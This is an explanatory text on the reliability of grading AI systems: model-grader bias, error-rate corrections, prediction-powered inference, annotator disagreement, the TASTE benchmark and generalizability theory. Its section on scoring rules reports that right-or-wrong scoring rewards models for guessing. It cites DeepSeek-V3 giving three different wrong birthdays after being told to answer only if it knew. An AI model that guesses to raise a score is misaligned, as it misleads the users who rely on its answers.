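Grades can depend on things unrelated to the quality of the work. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on marking students' work with language models. Grades changed when researchers reworded the input without changing its meaning, used different symbols for the grades, or listed the grades in a different order. An evaluator can measure this inconsistency by grading the same answer repeatedly and recording how often the most common grade appears, but this measure cannot detect bias.

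Bias is most harmful when it favours one system over another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model graders mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both graders judged Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's, and their raw grades put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

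A grader can apply a scoring rule perfectly and still give a misleading result if the rule rewards the wrong behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about right-or-wrong scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined scored this way.

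Suppose two systems can each correctly answer 300 of 400 factual questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. The one that says "I don't know" to the other 100 scores 75%, while the one that guesses scores 80% but gives its users about 80 false answers. Real models also guess. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

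Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $c$ in the instructions and deducting $c/(1-c)$ points for a wrong answer. A system whose answer is right with probability $q$ can then expect

$$q-(1-q)\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{q-c}{1-c}$$

points for answering. That is more than the zero points for "I don't know" only if $q$ is greater than $c$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guessing system's score falls to 60% while the other's stays at 75%.

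Kalai and colleagues base their argument on this reasoning about incentives, but offer no experiment showing that changing the benchmarks changes how models behave. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which depends on the user and the setting. For the health assistant, too large a penalty would favour a system that answers every question with "see a doctor".

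### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows how often the grader errs, they can correct the overall score without finding the individual mistakes. Let $\pi$ be the true share of acceptable answers, $s$ the chance that the grader passes an acceptable answer (its *sensitivity*), and $t$ the chance that it fails an unacceptable one (its *specificity*). Passes come from acceptable answers that the grader marks correctly and unacceptable ones that it marks wrongly, so the expected pass rate is

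$$p=\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-t).$$

Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives $p-(1-t)=\pi(s+t-1)$, and therefore

$$\pi=\frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. With $p=0.84$, $s=0.95$ and $t=0.60$, the corrected share is $0.44/0.55$, or 80.0%.

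Dividing by $s+t-1$ also magnifies the sampling error. The standard error grows from 1.83 to $1.83/0.55=3.33$ points. The 95% interval becomes roughly 73.5% to 86.5%, so the data no longer support the claim of at least 80%.

The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to quality. When J is close to 0, the correction becomes useless. This grader overstates a system's true share when that share is below about 89% and understates it when the share is higher. It also shrinks differences between systems, so a real gap of 10 points shows up as 5.5.

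### Error rates that are estimates, or differ between systems

In practice the developer has to estimate $s$ and $t$, usually by having experts mark some answers that the model grader has also marked. If the experts find $m_1$ acceptable answers and $m_0$ unacceptable ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\pi})=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}+\dfrac{(1-\pi)^2t(1-t)}{m_0}}{(s+t-1)^2}.$$

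Suppose physicians mark 200 more answers and find 160 acceptable. The standard error rises to 5.0 points and the interval widens to about 70% to 90%. The physicians should judge each answer as a whole, because if they only apply the rubric, they will miss the same dangerous doses as the grader, and the estimate of $t$ will be too high.

A judge's error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model judges to look for wrong labels in image benchmarks. After correction for the judges' error rates, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which of four image sets the error rates came from.

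The same problem can create a false difference between two systems. Suppose a new version of the health assistant is no better than the old one but writes more fluently, so the grader's specificity on its answers is only 50%. Its raw score is 86%, 2 points higher than the old version's. If the developer corrects that score using the old specificity of 60%, the result is 83.6%, and the false improvement grows to 3.6 points.

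In Fiedler's biology test, correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made an already wrong comparison worse. Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind with one grader and 22 behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. With separate error rates, the intervals no longer supported a false conclusion, but they were too wide to be useful, and one ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each system and reporting the difference in $J$ with an interval. A clear difference means that shared error rates are unsuitable, but they can also mislead when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the graders' $J$ did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 6 to 9 points when the real one was 0.3.

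### Combining a few expert grades with many model grades

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the expert grades to estimate the model grader's average error directly. It measures how far the grader's score exceeds the experts' on the small set, then subtracts that difference from the grader's score on the large set. If the grader passes 84% of the 200 extra answers and the physicians pass 80%, the method subtracts 4 points from the grader's 84% on the main test and again gets 80%.

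It belongs to a family of estimates that differ only in how much weight $\lambda$ they give to the model grades:

$$\hat{\pi}=\bar{y}+\lambda(\hat{p}_{\text{test}}-\hat{p}_{\text{expert}}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the experts' pass rate on the small set, and $\hat{p}_{\text{expert}}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$ are the model grader's pass rates on the small and large sets. Basic prediction-powered inference sets $\lambda=1$. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that gives the smallest variance, and Fiedler shows that $\lambda=1/J$ gives the correction for known error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for $\lambda=1$. In the health example, with 200 expert grades, the standard errors are:

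| Method | Weight $\lambda$ | With 400 model grades (points) | With unlimited model grades (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.44, or 0.65 with unlimited grades | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.82 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

With this grader, the developer would do better to use the physicians' 200 grades alone than to use them to correct the model's grades for its error rates. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. On AlpacaEval, an easier grading task, one model grader was accurate enough for the correction to help. If 80% of answers are acceptable, and a grader is equally good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable ones, it must be right about 89% of the time for the correction to beat expert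 grades alone.

The saving from PPI++ also has a ceiling. Even with unlimited model grades, the share of expert grades it saves cannot exceed

$$\rho^2=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)J^2}{p(1-p)},$$

the squared correlation between the model's grades and the experts'. For the health grader this is 36%, so 200 expert grades can do the work of at most about 312. With only 400 model grades, the saving is 24%. If a grader makes at least as many mistakes as the system it marks, at least half of the answers it fails are really acceptable, and the saving stays below half even when the grader does better than chance.

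Prediction-powered inference needs expert grades for each system, on the same mix of answers as the test. Suppose the physicians had marked answers from an older assistant, only 60% of which were acceptable. The grader would have passed 73% of those answers, and subtracting the 13-point excess from 84% would give 71%. The error-rate correction would still give 80% if $s$ and $t$ were the same for both assistants. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, despite its larger variance.

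### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the key | Wrong or outdated answers | Checking only failed answers can only raise the score |
| Executable checks | Biased or inconsistent graders | Tests can miss faults or demand one particular solution |
| Expert adjudication | Errors that take judgment to recognise | Experts are expensive and make mistakes |
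| Calibration against human grades | Steady error rates in a large set of grades | It corrects the total but not the individual grades |
| Partial credit and penalties | Rules that reward guessing or ignore degrees of quality | Someone has to choose the weights |

Mistakes in an answer key are easiest to find before anyone uses it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose organisers asked contributors to write out a full solution to each question, although the solutions played no part in the scoring. Several contributors found mistakes in their own questions while writing the solutions.

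Executable checks work best when the evaluator designs the questions for them. Many answers in theoretical physics are formulas with many equivalent forms. One rule-based grader that Ansari and colleagues audited gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key listed the same quantity as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Chandra and colleagues avoided both this problem and the errors of a model grader by supplying values for the variables and asking for a number. After the final runs, they still found that two questions had left a convention open, so they changed the key to accept each version the agents had used.

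Experts can review only the grades most likely to be wrong. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a model to mark pupils' answers to science questions, and it was right 70% of the time. When they set aside the 40% of grades with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was about 90%. If people marked the set-aside answers perfectly, overall accuracy would be about 94%. The confidence score combined several signals and was trained partly on human grades, because the model's own confidence was a weaker guide to whether a grade was correct.

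Calibration suits the developer's claim about a total, but it does not show which 32 unacceptable answers passed, so it is little help to someone trying to fix the assistant. Averaging over several graders reduces inconsistency but does not remove mistakes they all share.

Partial credit distinguishes a nearly complete answer from a useless one, but it can also give a dangerous answer a high score. An answer that meets ten of eleven equally weighted criteria scores 91%, even if it fails the eleventh by recommending a fatal dose. A minimum safety standard that every answer must meet, whatever its total score, prevents this.

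Some conclusions hold despite weak scoring. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, corrected its model grader's errors on 50 images from five systems, and no system moved more than one place in the ranking. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database queries in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods. An evaluator can first regrade a small sample to see whether the errors are large enough to affect the decision.

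### Systems that outperform their graders

As systems improve, a larger share of their apparent failures are mistakes by the grader. When 80% of the health assistant's answers are acceptable, 16 of the 64 that the grader fails are actually acceptable, or one in four. If the assistant improves until 95% are acceptable, the same grader fails 31 answers, and 19 of them are acceptable. The score is then 92%, below the true 95%, and the largest reduction PPI++ could make in the number of expert grades needed drops from 36% to 20%.

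When a strong system disagrees with the key, an evaluator should therefore check both the system's answer and the key. The checkers should not know which answer came from the system, because they may defer to a model with a good reputation. They should also check a random sample of answers marked correct, since a system can match a wrong key by making the same mistake or memorising it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one leading reward model, which scores other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the labels the paper identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Correcting the key can expose memorisation, because a system that has learned the old labels will lose accuracy on the items that changed.

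People can often check an answer they could not have produced. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose solutions were easy to verify but hard to guess, and working programs offer a similar advantage when the tests are good. Models can also direct experts to the items most worth checking. In the study of word meanings, a panel of models flagged 363 labels, and human reviewers corrected 211 of them. The reviewers made the final decisions, so a mistake shared by the models could not enter the key without a person's approval.

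These methods work less well for open-ended advice, where experts may be unable to recognise a better answer than their own. Calibration cannot help either, because it assumes the experts' grades are correct. If the health assistant correctly recommended a treatment that its graders wrongly thought useless, the corrected score would still count the answer as a failure. Asking more physicians with the same training would not reveal the mistake. The developer would need evidence that does not depend on their opinion, such as a clinical trial.

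## How to tell which kind of uncertainty is present

Suppose two physicians mark the same 100 answers from the health assistant and disagree on 24. One of them may have been careless, or they may read "where needed" differently. They may also have made different assumptions about facts missing from the users' questions, or they may hold different values. The count alone can't identify the cause, because any of these could produce it. Scores that change between runs are just as hard to interpret, because either the assistant's answers or the grader's marks may have changed. To find the cause, the developer can change one thing at a time and check whether the disagreement goes away.

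### A sequence of tests

| Test | Outcome and likely cause |
|---|---|
| Run the system again | Scores change: the system varies, or the grader does |
| Regrade the same answers | Marks change: the grader is inconsistent. Marks stay the same: the system caused the change between runs |
| Ask the same rater again some weeks later | The rater reverses many marks: carelessness or indecision. The rater repeats them: a steady difference between raters |
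| Clarify the rubric and rate again | Disagreement falls: the rubric was ambiguous |
| Add context to the question and rate again | Disagreement falls: the question lacked information |
| Ask several experts to adjudicate separately | They agree on one mark: a rater made an error. They split: error is a less likely explanation |
| Compare groups of raters | Groups differ steadily: they differ in values or in knowledge |

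The first two tests need no human raters, so they are a good place to start. When the developer ran the 400 questions twice, 40 results changed, which gave a within-item variance of 0.05. Suppose the model grader marks the first run's answers again and changes 12 marks. Half the share of changed marks estimates the variance, as before, so the grader accounts for 0.015 of the 0.05 and the assistant for the other 0.035. Almost a third of the apparent variability therefore comes from the grader, and users would never experience it. Regrading would not reveal a bias that the grader applies consistently.

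The same reasoning works for people. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that two raters pass a particular answer on any one occasion. Then

$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}_{\text{they disagree with each other}} = \underbrace{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}_{\text{they disagree with themselves, on average}} + \underbrace{(p_1-p_2)^2}_{\text{steady difference}}.$$

If each physician reverses 6 of the 100 marks when asked again, inconsistency accounts for about 6 of the 24 disagreements and steady differences for about 18.

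The developer next rewrites the phrase "where needed" and asks both physicians to mark the answers again. Suppose the disagreements fall from 24 to 14. People change some marks on any second reading, so the developer should compare this result with the repeat marking under the old wording. Adding missing facts, such as whether a user is pregnant, then reduces the disagreements to 11. About 6 of those still come from inconsistent marking, and the other 5 are steady differences over answers to users who want to stop a treatment.

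Expert adjudication can show whether one of the physicians is wrong about those five, but a single adjudicator isn't enough. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend treating an adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion, because a different adjudicator might decide otherwise. If several specialists also disagree, the developer can compare patients' judgments with physicians' after giving both groups the same briefing, so that a difference in knowledge isn't mistaken for a difference in values.

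These counts are rough, since a count of 5 out of 100 has a standard error of about 2, but the developer also learns which answers are in dispute. The developer needs a fresh sample of real questions to check whether the 400 questions resemble what users ask, because none of the seven tests shows this.

### Five sources of annotation problems

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make a similar argument about annotation, the work of attaching labels or ratings to data. They reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had done annotation, and identified five sources of problems, each with its own remedies. The last column matches each source to the nearest of the five kinds of uncertainty.

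| Source | What is wrong | Proposed remedy | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | Retrain raters, give them feedback or drop some | Weak scoring |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the label | Improve the instructions or the categories | Ambiguity |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the information needed to label it | Reprocess or remove items | Ambiguity (missing context) |
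| Subjectivity | The label depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories | Contested values |
| Identity | The rater is not from the population whose judgment the evaluator wants | Drop unsuitable raters | Limited evidence (unsuitable raters) |

Using a model's ratings in a study of what people prefer is an example of an identity problem. The ratings may look sensible, but they come from the wrong source.

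The wrong diagnosis can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that managers often treated all low agreement as error and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators, who then went unpaid. If the instructions were unclear, new annotators would disagree just as much.

Harvey and colleagues recommend two simple diagnostic tests. One is to let raters mark an item as impossible to rate, which separates a faulty item from faulty instructions. The other is to ask the same rater twice, which separates steady views from random error. Hardly anyone does this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported it. Harvey and colleagues also suggest using repeated questions to separate ambiguity from subjectivity, but this is more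 doubtful, because a physician who has settled on one reading of "where needed" will repeat the same marks just as reliably as one with firm values.

The framework is based on reading and interviews, and the study did not test whether the remedies work. All ten interviewees were researchers based in North America, so the study leaves out people who annotate for a living.

### Why agreement does not establish correctness

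Raters can agree because they share a mistake. Most annotation teams still judge quality by how often raters agree, since agreement is easy to calculate and needs no answer key. The health developer's grader is right on 88% of answers. If a second grader has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, the two will agree on about 83% of answers. If it makes the same mistakes, they will agree on every answer, though each is still right on only 88%.

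Teams can also raise agreement in ways that make the measurement worse. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team had trouble agreeing when it labelled each sentence, so it switched to longer passages. A remark repeated three times in a passage then counted only once, although repetition was part of what could influence a jury. Several interviewees said that high agreement doesn't imply correctness, but that they needed it for others to accept their data.

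### Inferring each rater's rules

Asking raters to explain every label takes time, and people's explanations often don't match how they decided. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues instead infer each rater's implicit rules from the labels alone in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), aiming to separate three causes of disagreement: mistakes about the task, unclear policy and differing values.

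In their method, a language model first lists safety-relevant concepts, such as "ammunition", that appear in a set of texts. After merging similar concepts, the researchers had 483. Software then records which concepts are present in each text, usually about ten. Finally, the researchers fit a simple model to each rater's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more, and the other learns rules such as "unsafe if A and B are both present". Both treat a text as safe unless something in it counts against it. Because every rater's model uses the same concepts, the researchers can list the rules that one rater follows and another doesn't.

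They first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. On a set of conversations about drugs and weapons, the version with weights predicted 73% to 82% of the labels. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% holds for three of the five raters on that set. The version with rules caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that the raters had called unsafe. In a controlled test, they told one model rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules recovered the difference. They also edited texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly made a rater object, and in most cases the rater's new label matched the prediction.

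The researchers then applied the method to the human ratings in DICES, the set of provocative chatbot conversations, and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They found three patterns:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This is a mistake about the task.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough.
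- Some objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the policy didn't clearly cover either.

Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks about Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

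Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. The older raters may care less about correcting false beliefs, expect less harm from them, or have a narrower idea of what "unsafe" means. A rater who objects to changing the subject may have found a gap in the policy or firmly believe that silence condones prejudice. The researchers also appear to have used all 123 people recruited for DICES, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, so some of the unusual rules may be the result of careless rating. The method is most useful for choosing which items to examine with the other tests. The health developer could use it to find the physicians who fail any answer that doesn't mention a doctor, and then ask them about the wording.

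### When models disagree where people do

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that language models, which are cheaper to consult than physicians, often disagree on the same items as people. They gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. In the seven studies where people agreed most, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the human coders were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. The pattern was nearly the same in the other seven studies.

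The researchers also rewrote the instructions for one task and had the human coders and the models label the texts again. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence that the new instructions helped, because the coders were the researchers themselves, who had written those instructions and already seen the texts. The models had neither advantage, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the human coders than before. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

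Disagreement among models is a useful way to find items for people to review, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model's label differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow both labels. Models and people can also disagree about a text because it is hard, even if only one label is right. If all the models make the same mistake, they won't disagree, so the developer should also check a random sample of the answers they agree on.

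Elangovan and colleagues show why a model's score on disputed items reveals little about its skill. If each expert picks the majority label with probability $p$, a further expert's expected accuracy is also $p$. On items that split five experts three to two, another expert should therefore score about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In their chest X-ray data, three radiologists matched the reference labels set by five others 95% of the time when the five were nearly or fully unanimous, but 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

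Combining scores from items on which experts agree and items on which they disagree can hide a real weakness in a model. In a test of spotting medical devices in X-rays, radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous images, using F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower on those images, but slightly better than the radiologists on the most divided ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately by level of expert agreement. A low score on the unanimous items suggests a fault in the model, unless the experts share an error.

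Another approach tries to calculate how much of a model's error comes from the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, have two new human raters label a small sample under the model's instructions. If people get a share $h$ of items wrong and the model gets a share $m$ wrong, the method attributes

$$T = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

to ambiguity in the task and the remaining $m-T$ to the model. The researchers worked with ordered categories, such as essay scores, and applied the formula separately to near misses and to errors of two or more levels. On four education tasks, $T$ differed by less than one percentage point between GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-5, which they took as evidence that it measures something fixed about the task.

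The formula produces much of that stability. With $h$ at 20%, cutting the model's errors from 50% to 40% changes $T$ only from 14.3% to 13.3%. If people and the model both get 20% wrong, the formula attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task, even if every error was on an item that nobody could label reliably. It doesn't account for whether people and the model failed on the same items. Xu and colleagues also assume that the original labels are right, which is often what is in doubt. Comparing errors item by item would be more informative. If the health grader's mistakes fall mostly on answers the physicians disagree on, the rubric is the first thing to examine.

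### A hard case: judging safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. That researcher's preference is the correct answer. Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other leading models scored as low as 41%, and all were within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing.

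The obvious reading is that models have poor judgment about research, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs | Use several hundred pairs made from new proposals | The gap between models and people mostly disappears |
| Disputed labels | Have several new researchers label every pair | Models do well where the researchers are unanimous |
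| Unclear question | State the criterion more clearly, or remove distracting text | Models' scores rise |
| Poor judgment | Carry out the proposals and compare the results | Experts predict which proposals succeed and models don't |

The test has too few pairs to measure scores precisely. If its 92 pairs were independent, the interval for Fable 5 would be 50% to 69%, and the interval for the 17-point gap to the human estimate would be about 4 to 30 points. But the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so they carry less information than 92 independent pairs would. If they carried only half as much, the interval for the gap would be −2 to 36 points. A model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below chance is little evidence that a model does worse than guessing.

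*Disputed labels.* Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement over all judgments was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, and requiring a large gap in scores raised it further. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement from transcripts of the discussions:

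| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the proposal confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answers the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

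Each of these causes would have produced the same low agreement, though only the misreadings are clearly errors. The remedies would also differ, since a study could resolve a disagreement about how well a technique works but not one about how much novelty matters.

By a rough calculation, random label errors explain little of Fable 5's low score. If each label is right with probability $a$, the other researchers' preferences are right equally often, and their errors are independent, then 77% agreement requires $a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77$, so $a$ is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and a model that scored 60% would actually be right about 64% of the time. A model as good as the researchers would have scored about 77%. Differing values are harder to rule out, because a model that weighed novelty less than these ten researchers did would lose points without judging badly.

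*Unclear question.* Each proposal answered a motivating question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The rubric told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. Models were given the same rubric but often focused on the question anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same one. On the 18 such pairs, removing the question raised models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though that is only about three pairs per model.

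Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, according to the researchers' post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, Fable 5 got only about four of the 18 right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so Fable 5 was probably applying a different criterion from the researchers'. For this model, misunderstanding the task explains a good part of the gap.

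Some evidence points to poor judgment by the models. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated preferences by up to 25 points. Order has nothing to do with quality, so disagreement about values can't justify these changes. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to score lower. More time to reason raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the others.

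The comparison with people is not quite fair. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models hadn't. One of the researchers behind the test replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Letting several copies of a model debate before answering would test how much discussion matters.

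Researchers could all agree on which proposal would turn out better and still be wrong. The only way to find out is to carry out the research, which is expensive. *TasteVal* (2026) partly does this by comparing AI systems with experts' own attempts at research tasks. At least two experts try each task with the same computing budget, time limit and coding model, and the best attempt sets the standard. The comparison is therefore based on results instead of preferences, although the best of several attempts is a higher standard than a typical expert would reach.

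The available evidence indicates that models often fail to predict these researchers' preferences, partly because they misapply the instructions. It doesn't yet show how well models would choose research that works.

### When clarifying a rule means choosing a value

Oesterling and colleagues themselves raise the strongest objection to this approach, which is that ambiguity and contested values are often the same problem. A policy that calls for answers that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is unclear, but anyone who tries to make it precise has to decide whose idea of freedom counts. Harvey and colleagues propose the same remedies for ambiguity and subjectivity, which suggests the two are hard to treat separately in practice.

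The objection applies to the health rubric. Limiting "where needed" to symptoms that point to danger spares people unnecessary visits to the doctor, while including any symptom that could turn out to be serious catches more illness early. A developer who picks one reading is choosing between these benefits, even if nobody notices. So if physicians disagree less after the rubric is rewritten, that doesn't prove wording was the only problem, because they may just be applying the developer's choice.

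The developer can still separate the two by asking raters about the rule as well as the answers. Suppose 30 physicians are shown both readings of "where needed", with figures on how often such symptoms turn out to be serious, and asked which reading the rubric should use. If 28 choose the same one, the wording was the main fault and an editor can fix it. If they split 18 to 12, the choice of reading is contested, and someone with the authority to decide should do so openly. Nearly all raters would probably accept changing "the maximum dose" to "the maximum daily dose" once they saw the problem.

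The distinction is one of degree, since people may not know what they value until they see how a rule works on real answers, but it still affects what the developer should do next. A physician who thinks the rubric should require more referrals can still apply a narrower rule correctly, so her marks will match her colleagues' and the developer will learn that she objects only by asking her.

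## Dividing a fixed budget among remedies

A developer who finds several kinds of doubt about the 84% can rarely afford every remedy. To choose among them, the developer needs to know not only the causes of the doubt but also how much precision another thousand questions or a second grader would add. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, lets an evaluator calculate this for the kinds of doubt that show up as scatter.

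### A pilot and a projection

The evaluator first runs a small pilot, or *G-study*, that combines every grader, prompt or run of interest with every item. The evaluator uses the results to estimate each source's *variance component*, its share of the total scatter in scores. The next step, the *design study* or D-study, is only a calculation that uses these components to predict the standard error of any evaluation the evaluator might run.

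Suppose the developer has four model graders each mark the same recorded answers twice. The second marking is necessary because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains, one observation per combination cannot separate a steady interaction from chance. The pilot gives these components:

| Source | Component | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.08 | Some answers are better than others |
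| Graders | 0.004 | Some graders are more lenient overall |
| Items by graders | 0.02 | Graders disagree about particular answers |
| Residual | 0.03 | A grader marks the same answer differently the second time |

With $n_i$ items, $n_g$ graders who each mark every answer, and $n_r$ markings by each grader, the predicted variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{0.08}{n_i}+\frac{0.004}{n_g}+\frac{0.02}{n_i n_g}+\frac{0.03}{n_i n_g n_r}.$$

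For 400 items, one grader and one marking, the four terms are 0.0002, 0.004, 0.00005 and 0.000075. They add up to 0.004325, and the square root is 6.6 percentage points. The grader component dominates the result because only more graders can reduce it, even though it looks the smallest in the table.

| Design | Grades needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one grader | 400 | 6.6 |
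| 400 questions, one grader, ten markings | 4,000 | 6.5 |
| 4,000 questions, one grader | 4,000 | 6.4 |
| 400 questions, four graders mark every answer | 1,600 | 3.5 |
| 400 questions, four graders mark 100 answers each | 400 | 3.6 |

Adding three graders nearly halves the error, while using ten times as many questions barely reduces it. Splitting the answers among four graders, as in the last row, is the best value. It requires no more grades than using one grader and is almost as precise as having all four grade every answer. But each answer gets only one grade, so the developer can't see which answers the graders disagree on.

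### Which graders the result should cover

The standard error of 6.6 points assumes that the graders were drawn independently from the population of graders to which the developer wants to generalise. If the developer only wants to know what share of answers this one grader would pass, the grader component drops out and the standard error is 1.8 points, about what the usual formula gives. The larger figure better suits the claim that answers are "acceptable", because that claim is about more than one grader's judgement.

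Panels of model graders rarely resemble random samples. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven models score 120 essays by learners of Chinese. They treated the raters as a representative sample of a larger population, but four of the seven models were versions of ChatGPT.

Models can also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Dividing nine votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

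$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

If the correlation stays the same, adding models cannot raise the number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But he found a similar figure, 2.0, on a test of choosing the better of two replies.

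Mixing models from different developers therefore does not guarantee independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reached the same conclusion for panels that share a prompt.

### Two benchmarks, two different purchases

Messing, whose variance shares for a safety benchmark and for MMLU appeared earlier, used them to work out what an evaluator should buy. His statistical model writes each score as

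$$Y=\mu+\alpha_{\text{item}}+\phi_{\text{prompt}}+\tau_{\text{temperature}}+\lambda_{\text{model}}+\text{interactions}+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. "Prompt" means the wording of the instructions, and "model" means the grader or, where an answer key does the scoring, the system under test. The interactions cover pairs of sources, such as a grader that is strict only about certain items.

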